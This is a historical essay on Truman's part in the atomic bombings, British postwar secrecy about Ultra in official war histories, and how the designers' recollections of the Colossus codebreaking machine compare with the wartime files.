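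Truman intervened over Kyoto, Japan's former capital. The Target Committee had ranked it first on its list of targets, but Stimson, who had visited the city in the 1920s, wanted it removed. On 24 July he told Truman that destroying it might leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against Russia. Truman emphatically agreed. The next day he wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and not at women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one".

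Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents*, takes this entry at face value. He thinks Stimson's exaggerated contrast between the two places convinced Truman that he was sparing a city and bombing a base. In support, Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility* notes that Stimson's briefing notes never indicate that he told Truman civilians would die, and that a sample announcement prepared for the President named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base".

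The bombing of Nagasaki may have surprised Truman. A telegram he saw on 24 July listed the first bomb "of tested type" as ready about 6 August and the second about 24 August. It left out the untested uranium bomb, so he could easily have expected a single attack in early August. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready, and General Marshall, the army chief of staff, wrote on the memo that nobody was to use it without the President's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that day that he had ordered a halt. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, the Commerce Secretary, Truman disliked the idea of killing "all those kids".

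Reviewers have mostly accepted Wellerstein's argument. Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, calls it novel and compelling, but objects that the book covers 1945 to 1950 too briskly and does not follow Truman's influence into later administrations. The Cipher Brief's *The Burden of the Bomb* finds the case about Kyoto strong "despite small blemishes". The Truman Library Institute's *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (2026) states the thesis more mildly, saying Truman had a role but not the central one.

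When Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed Truman on 25 April 1945, the first point in his memorandum was that one bomb "could destroy a whole city". On 6 June he gave Truman the Interim Committee's recommendations and said he was worried that the air force might leave Japan so "thoroughly bombed out" that the new weapon would have no fair background to show its strength. Truman laughed and said he understood, presumably meaning that an intact city was needed to show what the weapon could do.

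Bernstein thought Truman had deluded himself in claiming that the targets were "purely military". Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars do not share his own reading. Truman's journal entry is good evidence that he described the target wrongly in private, before he faced any public criticism. It cannot show whether he had misunderstood his advisers or preferred not to think about what they had told him.

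### Secrecy and self-justification

Wellerstein's argument reinterpreted papers that historians had been citing for years, including the journal, which they had cited since 1980. Several other errors in the official story also persisted after the secrecy that might have excused them had ended.

On 29 May 1945, Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State, wanted to tell Japan that it could keep its emperor. Stimson sympathised, but he and Marshall said the time was wrong, and Grew recorded only "certain military reasons, not divulged". According to Stimson's diary, the reason was that some of those present were not allowed to know about the bomb. This secrecy left Grew unable to explain a meeting he had attended, and by 1947 one of his former colleagues suspected that Stimson had prolonged the war to try out the weapon. In June 1947 Stimson wrote to Grew that he had feared looking weak while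 the fighting on Okinawa was going badly. No account written at the time of the meeting gives Okinawa as the reason. Stimson may have misremembered, but the bomb was no longer secret and he could have checked his diary.

Nobody outside government could compare Stimson's casualty figure with the planners' estimates for nearly forty years, because the files were closed. But secrecy did not force Stimson and his helpers to publish a figure without a source. Nor does it explain why Morton changed the Interim Committee's advice. Stimson had published the phrase "houses and other buildings most susceptible to damage". Ten years later, Morton left out the houses and wrote that the bomb was to hit "a military target surrounded by other buildings".

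In 1988 McGeorge Bundy, who had drafted Stimson's article, acknowledged that Stimson had overstated how far the administration considered other options. Groves's later recollections are less reliable. He tried to take credit for halting the bombing after Nagasaki, but papers from that week show that he did all he could to get the next bomb ready.

In a speech written for an off-the-record dinner with journalists in December 1945, Truman said that he had made "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" at Potsdam. The National Security Archive (2017) comments that he was claiming more responsibility than the historical record supports, because he had already gone along with advisers who meant to use the bomb as soon as it was ready.

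## War histories that left out codebreaking

After the war, British officials kept Ultra out of histories of the conflict for almost thirty years. Those histories described the campaigns in great detail but did not explain how Allied commanders had so often known where the enemy was.

### The instructions of 1945

The codebreaking organisation, renamed GCHQ after the war, pressed hardest for silence. *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) found that it wanted to keep its methods for use against future enemies. It also worried that if Germans learned the Allies had been reading Hitler's communications, they might say they were "not well and fairly beaten" and revive the myths of betrayal that had spread after 1918.

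Captured German files could have exposed Allied codebreaking even if the British files stayed locked up. The Allies held a mass of these files, and historians were going to use them. Anyone who compared the German and British files would notice Allied commanders responding to German moves faster than a spy could have reported them. At the end of July 1945 the Joint Intelligence Committee, the main forum for high-level British intelligence, told the Chiefs of Staff that the existence of the codebreaking source "should NEVER be disclosed". The solution was to tell official historians the secret and have them sign a document about hiding it in their books. Other officials would screen the drafts, and in February 1948 the committee issued a directive to the chief historians.

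A historian who knew nothing about Ultra might have discovered its existence and published it, whereas one who had been told about it and signed a promise of secrecy knew which questions to avoid. But officials did not tell even these historians everything. Michael Howard learned about Ultra in 1958, but knew nothing of Britain's organised programme of strategic deception until a former MI5 officer, J. C. Masterman, showed him a history of it in the late 1960s.

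Winston Churchill's six volumes of memoirs, published between 1948 and 1954, reached far more readers than any official history. Reynolds's *In Command Of History* uses the drafts and correspondence to show that Whitehall censored the memoirs to conceal Bletchley Park, and that Churchill also made cuts to avoid offending world leaders. Aldrich thinks Churchill needed no reminding to keep Ultra secret. Churchill argued with officials over the telegrams he wanted to print. GCHQ feared that their exact text would help the Russians break other British messages sent in the same cipher, and Churchill agreed to paraphrase them after dinner with the head of the Secret Intelligence Service in June 1948. A scholar who quotes a telegram from the memoirs could therefore be quoting a paraphrase instead of the original.

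Wartime cover stories also left historians with other explanations for what Ultra had made possible. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British intelligence, described them in a Cambridge talk, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993). Before attacking a supply ship found through Ultra, British forces in the Mediterranean had to place an aircraft or submarine where it would sight the ship and send a report the enemy could overhear. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25. In the Atlantic, the British spread stories of a miraculous radar that could detect submerged U-boats from hundreds of miles away. A historian reading the naval signals afterwards would find a real sighting before each sinking and have little reason to look for another cause.

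The naval historians Stephen Roskill and Arthur Marder reportedly objected angrily to the restrictions but obeyed them. Donald McLachlan had to remove Ultra from his 1968 book on naval intelligence, and the publisher marked the deletions with asterisks. The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield, who probably knew the secret, came closest to a public warning. In 1951 he wrote that governments gave the historian "the key to all the drawers but one" and spread the belief that the last drawer held nothing important.

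### The Battle of the Atlantic, told twice

In the preface to *War at Sea 1939-1945* (Roskill, 1954), the official history of the war at sea, the editor wrote that the historians had enjoyed full access to official records, though they had respected the requirements of military "security". The published text did not cite closed files, on the grounds that readers could not check them. A fully referenced version was printed confidentially for use inside the government.

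The first volume covered the war up to December 1941. Ludovic Kennedy, who had served in a destroyer during the hunt for the *Bismarck*, reviewed it for The Spectator in *The Naval War* (1954). He wrote that "[n]othing of interest or importance has been omitted", and he explained the navy's early misfortunes partly by saying that British intelligence "seems to have been as poor as the enemy's was good". His judgement of British intelligence was fair for 1939 and 1940, since Bletchley did not begin reading naval Enigma regularly until June 1941. But the volume also covered the following six months, when Ultra was at its most valuable in the Atlantic, and Kennedy had no way of knowing about Ultra's role.

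In the second volume, Roskill (1957) titled his chapter on the defeat of the U-boats in spring 1943 "The Triumph of the Escorts". The chapter's tables set out the work of the escort groups, the support groups that reinforced them, and the aircraft.

Even the official list of enemy losses had a false entry for U-110. It recorded the submarine as sunk on 9 May 1941, but the navy had first captured it, with a working Enigma machine and codebooks on board. Roskill (1959) corrected this in *The Secret Capture* but withheld how the capture had helped codebreaking.

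Hinsley's official history began to replace these accounts in 1979, though officials had commissioned it only partly for the sake of accuracy. The Cabinet Secretary, Burke Trend, proposed it in 1969, after the memoirs of the Soviet agent Kim Philby had made British intelligence look foolish. Trend's committee also admitted that the existing war histories were "misleading". To reassure the secret services, Trend distinguished between a history of what intelligence had achieved, which could perhaps be published, and a history of how it had done so, which could not. Hinsley's volumes left out individuals' names, so they did more to explain the war than to credit particular codebreakers.

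*The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992), a lecture given at King's College London, divides the Atlantic campaign into two victories with a long setback between them. U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941. Once Bletchley was reading naval Enigma, the Admiralty could route convoys around the waiting submarines, and average losses fell to 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. From February to December 1942, the Atlantic U-boats used a new four-rotor Enigma that Bletchley could not read. Rerouting worked again that winter, until there were too many U-boats to avoid. From late March 1943 the escorts attacked the submarines around the convoys, and by the end of May Germany had withdrawn its U-boats from the North Atlantic.

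Leaving out Ultra distorted Roskill's account of 1941 much more than his account of 1943. Hinsley credits the success of rerouting in 1941 to Ultra alone. For 1943 he names many of the same causes as Roskill, including long-range aircraft, better radar and small carriers, and says that Ultra increased their effect, so "The Triumph of the Escorts" was an incomplete but reasonable title.

Hinsley's figures also need some care. He cites a calculation that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping in the second half of 1941, but in his talk the following year he gave the same saving for the last four months alone. Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, from the Atlantic to the Mediterranean during that half-year. Hinsley attributes the move to Ultra too, because Ultra had led the British to so many Axis supply ships there, but this effect was less direct than steering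 a convoy away from danger.

### The convoy cipher

For much of this campaign, German codebreakers were also reading Allied messages. The British and American navies shared Naval Cipher No. 3, which carried sailing dates, routes and meeting points for Atlantic convoys. According to *Revealed* (Joseph, 2002), the Germans broke it in March 1942 and Bletchley discovered this in August, but the Admiralty did not replace it until June 1943.

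A US Navy internal history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, describes how slowly the Americans reached the same conclusion. Their Atlantic Section, which studied decrypted U-boat traffic, often saw messages telling submarines to expect a convoy. These proved little, because agents or aircraft might have supplied the information. The section grew more suspicious on 18 February 1943, when U-boat headquarters rearranged its patrol lines within half an hour and then attacked a convoy very successfully. In mid-May, three German messages with an extra layer of encipherment provided proof. The analysts gained access to the convoy files, matched the messages to particular Allied dispatches and persuaded their superiors. The navies introduced a new cipher on 10 June, but by the autumn the Americans had shown that the Germans were reading that one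 too.

Secrecy inside the Allied navies had contributed to the delay. The analysts had not been receiving the dispatches that rerouted convoys, and had to fight even for daily estimates of the convoys' positions. Nobody seemed to know how many times a given message went out, or in which ciphers.

The surviving experts and veterans disagreed about who was to blame. Ralph Erskine, a historian of codebreaking, told Joseph that the Admiralty had been slow to produce and distribute a replacement, but that Bletchley "ought to have banged the drum more". Sarah Baring, who had worked in both places, blamed the Admiralty. After the war, a Commander Tighe wrote a report for the Admiralty. Its readers found it so disturbing that only three copies were made. According to a digest of the report, small economies in cipher security "very nearly lost us the war". That may be too strong, because the Allies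 were also losing ships in 1942 for lack of escorts, aircraft and readable Enigma messages.

Joseph's newspaper article, timed to a BBC series in July 2002, presented the failure as a revelation, but Hinsley had already mentioned it to his Cambridge audience in 1993. He said the Germans read the cipher only until the end of 1942, whereas the American evidence shows that they read it well into 1943.

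In 1954, Roskill disclosed in his first volume that the Germans had read British naval messages until August 1940. Official histories could admit that Germany had broken British ciphers but not that Britain had broken German ones, so Kennedy naturally concluded that Germany had the better intelligence. The secrecy made British officials look less competent than they were.

### Poland, Winterbotham and Coventry

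British rules did not bind authors in Poland or France. Władysław Kozaczuk published the first book on Enigma in Warsaw in 1967, describing the Polish contribution to breaking it. Hardly anyone outside Poland noticed. Publication in Polish must have limited the book's readership, but British secrecy also mattered, because historians who did read it could not check it against Bletchley's records. In 1973 Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer who had worked with the Polish codebreakers, supported the Polish claims in his own book.

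The Poles are now recognised as the first to break Enigma, though writers still differ on how much credit their work deserves. In 1993 Hinsley said that the Polish machine had helped the designers of the British bombe "a little", and that the bombe was about fifteen times more powerful. His comparison covers only the machines and leaves out the Poles' earlier work on Enigma's wiring.

The official ban on mentioning Ultra eased in spring 1974, and F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* came out that year. Aldrich gives several reasons why the government allowed its publication. Some officials wanted a success story to set against Philby. Others thought journalists would soon uncover the secret anyway. A third reason, suggested by the historian David Kahn, is that some countries had kept using old Enigma machines, to the benefit of British and American codebreakers, and those machines were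 wearing out by the 1970s.

Winterbotham had organised the distribution of Ultra to commanders, but he was not a codebreaker and wrote mostly from memory. In *Ultra revelations*, Randell (2017) recalls that Winterbotham's book caused a sensation. He quotes its description of a machine that had a "bronze coloured face, like some Eastern Goddess" and was to become the oracle of Bletchley.

Louis Tordella, a veteran American codebreaker and former deputy head of the National Security Agency, reviewed the book for American intelligence readers in *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham* and called it "a prolific source of misinformation". The book described a single decryption machine, which it likened to a goddess. None of the dozens of Bletchley people Tordella knew had heard of a goddess, and Britain had almost two hundred of the machines, called bombes, by 1944. Winterbotham also wrote that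 the Japanese navy used Enigma, which it never did, and he scarcely mentioned the German navy's version, on which the Atlantic campaign had depended.

Tordella thought it "most helpful" that the book was so inaccurate, since foreign governments would have learned more from an accurate one about what codebreakers could do. His list of its errors was classified secret, so the book's readers could not see it for more than twenty years, until the CIA released it in 1996.

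Winterbotham's most durable story was about Coventry, which German bombers devastated on the night of 14 November 1940. He wrote that a decrypt had named the city that afternoon, and that Churchill chose not to evacuate it because an evacuation might have revealed the codebreaking. Other writers turned this into a story of Churchill deliberately sacrificing the city.

The files that opened later do not support the claim that Churchill sacrificed Coventry to protect Ultra. Enigma decrypts had warned of a large raid, code-named "Moonlight Sonata", but did not identify Coventry as the target, so he could not have sacrificed the city to protect them. The Air Staff mainly expected an attack on London or the country around it. Churchill was leaving the capital on the afternoon of the raid when he read the latest warning, and he turned back because he thought London would be bombed. Hinsley went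 further in 1992 and found "no substance" in claims that Ultra had been of any use during the Blitz.

The story was believable partly because commanders really did have to limit their use of Ultra, as the staged sightings in the Mediterranean show. People who first read about this rule in 1974 could easily imagine an extreme case of it.

Many writers exaggerated Ultra's importance once they were free to discuss it. Deutsch's *The Influence of Ultra on World War II* describes a flood of new information after Bertrand and Winterbotham published their accounts. Bell (2001), reviewing *Decoding History*, a study of Ultra in the Atlantic, says that historians rushing to rewrite the war frequently inflated Ultra's significance.

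### Pearl Harbor

In 1945 and 1946, a US congressional inquiry revealed that American analysts had been reading Japan's diplomatic cipher before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. British officials were dismayed because they feared the disclosure would prompt questions about German ciphers.

Early disclosure did not prevent conspiracy theories. Tom Johnson, a historian at the National Security Agency, traces them in *What Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor*. Within a year of the inquiry, the journalist George Morgenstern had published a book accusing the Roosevelt administration of gross negligence. Charles Beard, one of the country's best-known historians, then argued that Roosevelt had manoeuvred Japan into firing first. In the early 1950s, Charles Tansill of Georgetown University claimed that the President had withheld warnings from Hawaii so that the attack would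 succeed.

The decrypts showed that relations with Japan were breaking down, but the diplomatic messages contained no military plans. The information that could have located the Japanese carriers was in a naval code that the Americans did not break until February 1942. In a 1962 study, Roberta Wohlstetter argued that officials had missed the useful warnings among many irrelevant ones, and for a while her explanation seemed to settle the matter.

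In 1977 Britain and the United States began releasing millions of pages of wartime signals intelligence, and the theories about Pearl Harbor returned. John Toland's *Infamy* (1982) relied on an anonymous "Seaman Z", who believed he had plotted radio signals from the approaching Japanese fleet. Navy experts later interviewed him and found he did not know who had identified the signals as Japanese, or how. John Costello speculated that Churchill had known of the attack in advance, and thought it suspicious that Britain had not released its intercepts for the preceding weeks.

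Johnson attributes much of this to politics, since many of the accusers already hated Roosevelt. Secrecy also contributed. The government had held its first investigations in private, blamed the two commanders in Hawaii, and then refused to publish army and navy reports that criticised Washington. By the time it opened the files, its opponents had good reason to think it had been hiding something. Disclosure still helped, because historians could answer Tansill from documents within a few years. Nobody could have refuted a false claim about Ultra that way before the 1970s.

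### Did Ultra shorten the war?

Hinsley estimated in 1993 that Ultra had shortened the war in Europe "by not less than two years and probably by four". He rejected the idea that it had won the war. Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from it, and he thought that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain would eventually have beaten Germany without it.

He reached this figure by imagining how the war would have gone without Ultra. Rommel would probably have taken Egypt in the summer of 1942, which would have delayed the Allied conquest of North Africa by at least a year. U-boats would have sunk far more shipping, leaving too little for an invasion of France in 1944. By 1945 the Germans would have finished their coastal defences and brought in new submarines and jet aircraft. He therefore put the Normandy landings in 1946 at the earliest and thought the campaign that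 followed would have been longer.

The early steps are the best supported, because the files show when a decrypt reached a commander, what else he knew and what he ordered next. General Auchinleck, who commanded in the Middle East in 1942, said at the time that without Ultra Rommel "would certainly have got through to Cairo". Hinsley gave Ultra less credit for Alamein that October, where he thought Britain's advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft counted for more.

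The later steps of Hinsley's argument assume that no one else would have done anything to change the course of the war. A member of his Cambridge audience asked about the atomic bomb, which was ready in August 1945, three months after Germany's actual surrender. Hinsley replied that proper counterfactual history could not take the bomb into account, but conceded that the Allies might well have dropped it on Germany. Leaving it out is odd, because its date is known and the Manhattan Project did not depend on reading Enigma. If the bomb had forced Germany to surrender in late 1945 or early 1946, Ultra would have shortened the war by less than a year.

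The Soviet army is an even bigger problem for Hinsley's estimate, which requires Germany to hold out in the east until 1947 or later. In his 1992 lecture, he had listed the outcome there among the questions that nobody could answer. His estimate also removes only the Allies' codebreaking. If neither side had had codebreakers, the Allies would have lost Ultra but kept their own convoy messages secret. According to the US Navy's history, German success against the convoy cipher had lengthened the war.

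Ultra very probably shortened the war, given its effect on the campaigns in North Africa and the Atlantic. The estimate of two to four years holds only if one ignores the atomic bomb and assumes the Soviet advance would have stalled, and people who repeat it seldom mention either condition.

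## Colossus in late recollections and in released files

Winterbotham's readers learned about Enigma in 1974, but Colossus, the electronic machine that Bletchley Park used against the Tunny cipher, was still secret. A computer scientist interviewed its designers the following year, when neither he nor they could see the wartime files. Historians got the files decades later and could check the designers' memories against them.

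### How Colossus attacked Tunny

A Tunny message was in teleprinter code, which represents each character by five on-or-off pulses. A cipher attachment made by the German firm Lorenz scrambled the pulses with twelve wheels. Five, which Bletchley called the chi wheels, moved one place with every character. Another five, the psi wheels, moved only when the last two wheels drove them. To read a message, the codebreakers needed the pattern of pins on each wheel and the wheel's starting position. The patterns at first stayed the same for weeks or months, but the starting positions changed with every message.

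In August 1941 a German operator sent a long message twice on the same cipher machine settings, with small alterations. John Tiltman, a career army codebreaker, used this mistake to recover the stream of characters that the machine had added to the text. Bill Tutte, a young Cambridge graduate, led the work of deducing the machine's full structure from that stream, though nobody at Bletchley had seen it.

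Late in 1942 the Germans stopped transmitting the starting positions, and Tutte devised a statistical way to find them. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, explains the method in Communications of the ACM. It uses the changes between neighbouring characters. Whenever the psi wheels stood still, they added the same thing to two characters in a row, so their effect on the change cancelled out, leaving the change in the German text combined with the change in the chi wheels. Some changes are much more common than others in German, and the first two of the five channels tend to agree, either both changing or both staying the same. An analyst could therefore test the first two chi wheels alone, which had 1,271 possible joint positions, instead of all five, which had 22 million. At each position, the analyst removed the two wheels' effect from the message and counted how often the two channels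 agreed. The highest count probably marked the true position.

The mathematics was only counting, but far too much to do by hand. Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, took charge of mechanising it in February 1943. His first machine, nicknamed Heath Robinson after a cartoonist who drew absurd contraptions, read two loops of paper tape, one carrying the message and the other the wheel sequence. Charles Wynn-Williams, a physicist at the radar research establishment who had built electronic counters for particle experiments before the war, designed its counters and logic circuits. The Post Office's research station at Dollis Hill in London built the tape equipment.

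Tommy Flowers, who ran the switching group at Dollis Hill, proposed getting rid of the second tape. In Colossus, electronic circuits generated the wheel patterns, so the engineers no longer had to keep two tapes in step and could run the message at 5,000 characters a second, compared with 2,000 on Heath Robinson. In *The Design of Colossus* (1983), Flowers shares the credit for designing the first machine with Sidney Broadhurst and William Chandler. Allen Coombs joined them for the later ones. The first Colossus used about 1,500 valves (vacuum tubes) and its successors 2,400. Ten machines were working when Germany surrendered.

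Colossus usually found the positions of the chi wheels but did not decrypt messages. A different section then worked out the other wheels by hand and used separate machines to produce the German text. Turing had little to do with Colossus, though journalists often name him as its inventor. His contribution to Tunny was an earlier pencil-and-paper method for finding the wheel patterns.

### Randell's inquiry

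In about 1971 Brian Randell, a professor of computing science at Newcastle, was collecting early papers on computers for a book. He sent his list to colleagues, and one of them asked why Turing was not on it. *A Turing Enigma* (Randell, 2012) describes how he then tried to find out what Turing had done during the war, and in particular whether Turing had met the mathematician John von Neumann and planned the modern computer with him, as Lord Halsbury had claimed in print. Halsbury could not remember where he had heard this. Randell never confirmed the story and now tends to think it is a legend.

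His letters brought him information he had not been looking for. Donald Michie, who had worked in Newman's section, replied that Turing and others had been familiar with high-speed electronic machines years before ENIAC, the American machine most people then considered the first electronic digital computer. Jack Good, another of Newman's codebreakers, had already briefly described a classified British machine of 1943 in an obscure paper. Flowers confirmed that the machines had been electronic and were still secret.

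Randell wrote to the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, asking him to declassify them. Heath refused in January 1972, saying that the wartime operation "still has important current implications", according to the BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*. He promised a detailed official report, which the engineer Don Horwood finished in 1973, but it too was classified. Randell notes that for some time Heath's refusal was the only unclassified official document he knew of that amounted to an admission that Britain had built such a machine.

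After Winterbotham's book came out, Randell tried again. People warned him not to approach the Prime Minister a second time, so in November 1974 he wrote to Sir Leonard Hooper, a former head of GCHQ who had moved to the Cabinet Office. In May 1975 officials agreed to release some photographs and to let Randell interview the designers once they had briefed the designers on what they could discuss. Randell had to submit his account for approval before publishing it.

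Between October and December 1975, Randell recorded Flowers twice and Chandler, Broadhurst, Coombs, Newman and Michie once each, while the historian David Kahn interviewed Good in Virginia. Computer Weekly's *One man’s mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine* reports that the interviewees had no diaries or paperwork to consult. The events were thirty years old, few of the men had known much about other groups' work, and many had deliberately tried to forget. Randell found it hard to establish even the order of events, especially for the Robinson machines.

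Good and Michie had helped to write the *General Report on Tunny*, but it was still classified, so they could not use it to check their memories.

Officials received Randell's draft in April 1976 and had him remove any explicit statement that the machines were for codebreaking. That June he presented it at a conference at Los Alamos, with Coombs there to help answer questions. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's designers, was in the audience. Bob Bemer, an American computing pioneer who sat nearby, recalled looking at Mauchly and seeing a jaw drop for the first time in his life. Bemer also wrote that Randell had found part of Colossus's tape reader in a drawer at Bletchley, but Randell corrects him in a footnote, saying that one of the Colossus team had found it.

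In early 1977 a BBC television series told viewers what Colossus was for but showed the wrong German cipher machine, one made by Siemens, and the mistake lasted for years. IEEE Spectrum's *UK Colossus Mark I First Started Cracking Wartime Codes 76 Years Ago* dates the official disclosure of the machine's purpose to 1996 and credits it to the American government rather than the British.

### The designers' story and the wartime letters

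Randell published his paper in 1980, and most later writers built on it. In the usual version, Flowers offered Bletchley an electronic machine, the codebreakers turned him down, and he built it anyway at his own expense. The codebreakers were astonished when it arrived. Haigh and Priestley (2020), in *Contextualizing Colossus*, checked this story against Bletchley's wartime correspondence. They also examined two later accounts, by the journalist Paul Gannon, who used newly released files for his 2006 book, and the philosopher Jack Copeland, who has written extensively about Turing.

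Randell had reported that Flowers failed to get official support from Bletchley and instead obtained authorisation from Gordon Radley, the director of Dollis Hill. Copeland and Gannon agreed that Bletchley had said no. Flowers gave a milder account in his memoir, writing that his suggestion of February 1943 met "considerable scepticism" because people doubted that so many valves could work reliably together. Heath Robinson then took priority, and Dollis Hill could decide for itself what to do about the electronic machine.

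Newman's notes to Edward Travis, who ran Bletchley Park, also show that he was following Flowers's design closely and wanted it to go ahead. On 1 March 1943 he called Flowers's idea "basically the right sort of approach" and was pleased that Dollis Hill would work on both machines at once, since the simpler one would be insurance against delays with the other. On 12 March he wrote that the engineers were "putting the simple machine with tapes first, as we want". Gannon cited this letter as evidence that Bletchley had rejected Colossus, while Haigh and Priestley take it to mean that both sides had agreed which machine to finish first. The rest of the letter supports Haigh and Priestley. It describes a revised design that kept the message on tape and used valves only for the wheels, which Newman said removed the main objection to the earlier scheme, its lack of flexibility.

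There is even less evidence that Flowers paid for much of Colossus himself. The Centre for Computing History's *Tommy Flowers* still states that the £1,000 he received after the war "did not even cover his investment". Yet on 20 February 1943 General Hastings Ismay, Churchill's chief military adviser, had authorised the Post Office to provide "every facility in the way of staff and materials" for mechanising the attack on Tunny. When Radley worried about supplies in May, Bletchley's deputy director reminded the Post Office that it could invoke the Chiefs of Staff to get components released. Ismay's note does not mention Colossus, which Flowers was only just proposing, and nobody can prove that Flowers never bought a part with his own money. But with such backing he had no reason to run up debts. In his memoir, he attributes the speed of the work to the engineers' "absolute priority" in obtaining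 materials, and adds that the United States supplied valves and an electric typewriter.

The account of the codebreakers' astonishment comes from Flowers. He said in a 1970s interview that they "just couldn't believe it" when they saw the machine working, and he doubted that they had understood his proposal until then. But Newman had forecast in his letter of 12 March 1943 that the electronic machine would handle fifty messages a day, compared with six to eight for the simpler machine. On 28 November he told Travis how to divide the work "pending the arrival of 'Colossus'", and on 2 January he expected the machine in about ten days.

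Colossus did exceed expectations in one respect, its advantage over the Robinsons. By March 1944 it was handling about fifteen messages a day, while each Robinson handled only one. Both figures were well below Newman's forecast, but the gap between the machines was about twice as wide as he had predicted. Staff who had not seen his letters may well have been amazed, but Newman and Travis already expected Colossus to handle far more messages than a Robinson.

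Flowers and Randell both said Colossus took eleven months to build, and Copeland said ten. Either figure is about right for the interval between the proposal and the finished machine, but the work was not continuous, because Flowers and his colleagues were busy with other things for much of that time. Several teams at Dollis Hill worked intensively on Heath Robinson until June 1943, and in May Flowers was often at Bletchley testing equipment for the bombes. Writers have also claimed that he thought of Colossus only after parts of Heath Robinson had been tested and found inadequate, which would leave much less than ten months to build it.

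Haigh and Priestley suspect that Colossus became the main job at Dollis Hill only around September 1943. Four months was enough to build Colossus because much of the machine already existed. The tape reader had already worked in Heath Robinson, and the engineers were developing new logic and counting circuits for the production Robinsons. Only the circuits that imitated the cipher machine's wheels, which used most of the valves, were unique to Colossus.

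In his memoir, Flowers also wrongly wrote that the machine entered service in early December 1943, and the Centre for Computing History gives December for its delivery. His 1944 diary, which his family let Haigh and Priestley read, records that it reached Bletchley on 18 January and completed its first job on 5 February. It may have first run at Dollis Hill in December. The machine also did not work smoothly at first. Flowers wrote in the memoir that its reliability impressed the codebreakers, but an American at Bletchley reported on 23 February that it was "in continual repair", and Chandler remembered many valves failing catastrophically.

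Flowers also recalled that Bletchley did not ask for more machines after the first one succeeded, and that he ordered parts in advance because he was sure the request would come. But Newman was already writing about "Colossus 2" and "Colossus 3" on 7 February, two days after the first job. Flowers probably did start making parts early, since he recalls this in some detail, but Bletchley was expecting more machines.

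### A quarrel about Enigma

Haigh and Priestley think Flowers's memory had merged two projects. When the German navy added a fourth rotor to Enigma in 1942, Bletchley needed much faster bombes. Wynn-Williams designed an electronic unit for a new model called Cobra. The Dollis Hill engineers judged it unworkable, and Flowers promoted his own design. Harold Keen, who built the existing bombes at the British Tabulating Machine Company, then produced a rival machine called Mammoth. It used relays (electromagnetic switches) instead of valves, and Flowers declared it hopeless.

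Gordon Welchman, who was overseeing the new bombes, was furious. In a memorandum of 4 June 1943 he complained of the "reckless use of valves by Mr. Flowers" and wanted Flowers and Radley removed from the work. He passed on Wynn-Williams's remark that "Flowers' idea of co-operation is to run things himself". By August Welchman had decided that the case for valves in the bombes was very weak. He recommended building only twelve Cobras, none of them with Flowers's unit, and Keen's machines eventually made up most of Britain's fast bombes.

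In mid-1943, then, someone important at Bletchley was indeed rejecting Flowers's electronics, but for use in the bombes. That November Welchman asked his contacts to find the parts needed to finish "Flowers' valve engine, known as Colossus". He had recently moved from Enigma to a post coordinating machinery for all of Bletchley, and because of compartmentalisation he may not have known before then that Flowers was also working for Newman.

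The theory would explain why Flowers remembered hostility that does not appear in Newman's letters. It also accounts for an inconsistency in the heroic version, in which Flowers and Radley built Colossus in secret to avoid a confrontation, yet in those same months were openly threatening to go over Welchman's head about the bombes. The theory is still a guess about one man's memory. Flowers might have remembered sceptical remarks from February 1943 that nobody wrote down.

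The files also have a serious gap. Haigh and Priestley found nothing on the building of Colossus in the Post Office archive, and no mention of the machine in Bletchley's records between April and October 1943. Any refusal, change of mind or private decision by Flowers would have to appear in those months. Haigh and Priestley themselves rely on late recollections for their September date. In fragmentary notes written near the end of his life, Newman remembered the need for a faster machine becoming clear that month. Good recalled that money for Colossus became available only after Heath Robinson had succeeded in the summer. If Good was right, Bletchley did withhold money at first, which is closer to Flowers's story than Newman's friendly letters of March suggest.

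Copeland therefore had reasonable grounds for part of his account. He relied on Flowers, the chief designer, who knew more about the machine than anybody else and had consistently described the codebreakers as doubtful. Copeland was also right that the idea came from Flowers and not from Turing. The *General Report* of 1945 says that Colossus was "entirely the idea of Mr. Flowers". The letters show that Bletchley's leaders knew Colossus was coming, and they make an outright refusal in March 1943 very unlikely. They do not show how much help Bletchley gave over the following six months. Haigh and Priestley quote a May 1943 order for 24 Robinsons but no order for the first Colossus.

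### Was Colossus the first computer?

At Los Alamos, Randell described Colossus as a "special-purpose program-controlled electronic digital computer" and thought ENIAC was the best comparison. He later told the BBC that ENIAC "was not the first computer, it was the 11th", counting the ten Colossi ahead of it. In 2015 the Royal Mail issued a stamp calling Colossus the "world's first electronic digital computer". *Rediscovering Colossus, the First Large-Scale Electronic Computer* (James, 2025) says Colossus has finally won recognition as the first programmable electronic digital computer.

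In *Colossus and Programmability*, Haigh and Priestley (2018) argue that Colossus was neither programmable nor a computer. They know of nobody who called it a computer in the 1940s. In Newman's section, "computer" meant the servicewomen who compiled tables by hand, while elsewhere people were starting to use the word for machines that did arithmetic. George Stibitz, who built several such machines at Bell Labs, defined a computer in 1945 as something that could automatically carry out a series of additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions and store results for use in later steps. ENIAC fits that definition, but Colossus does not, because it could only count. Good believed that it could almost have multiplied two numbers, but not in the time that each cycle allowed.

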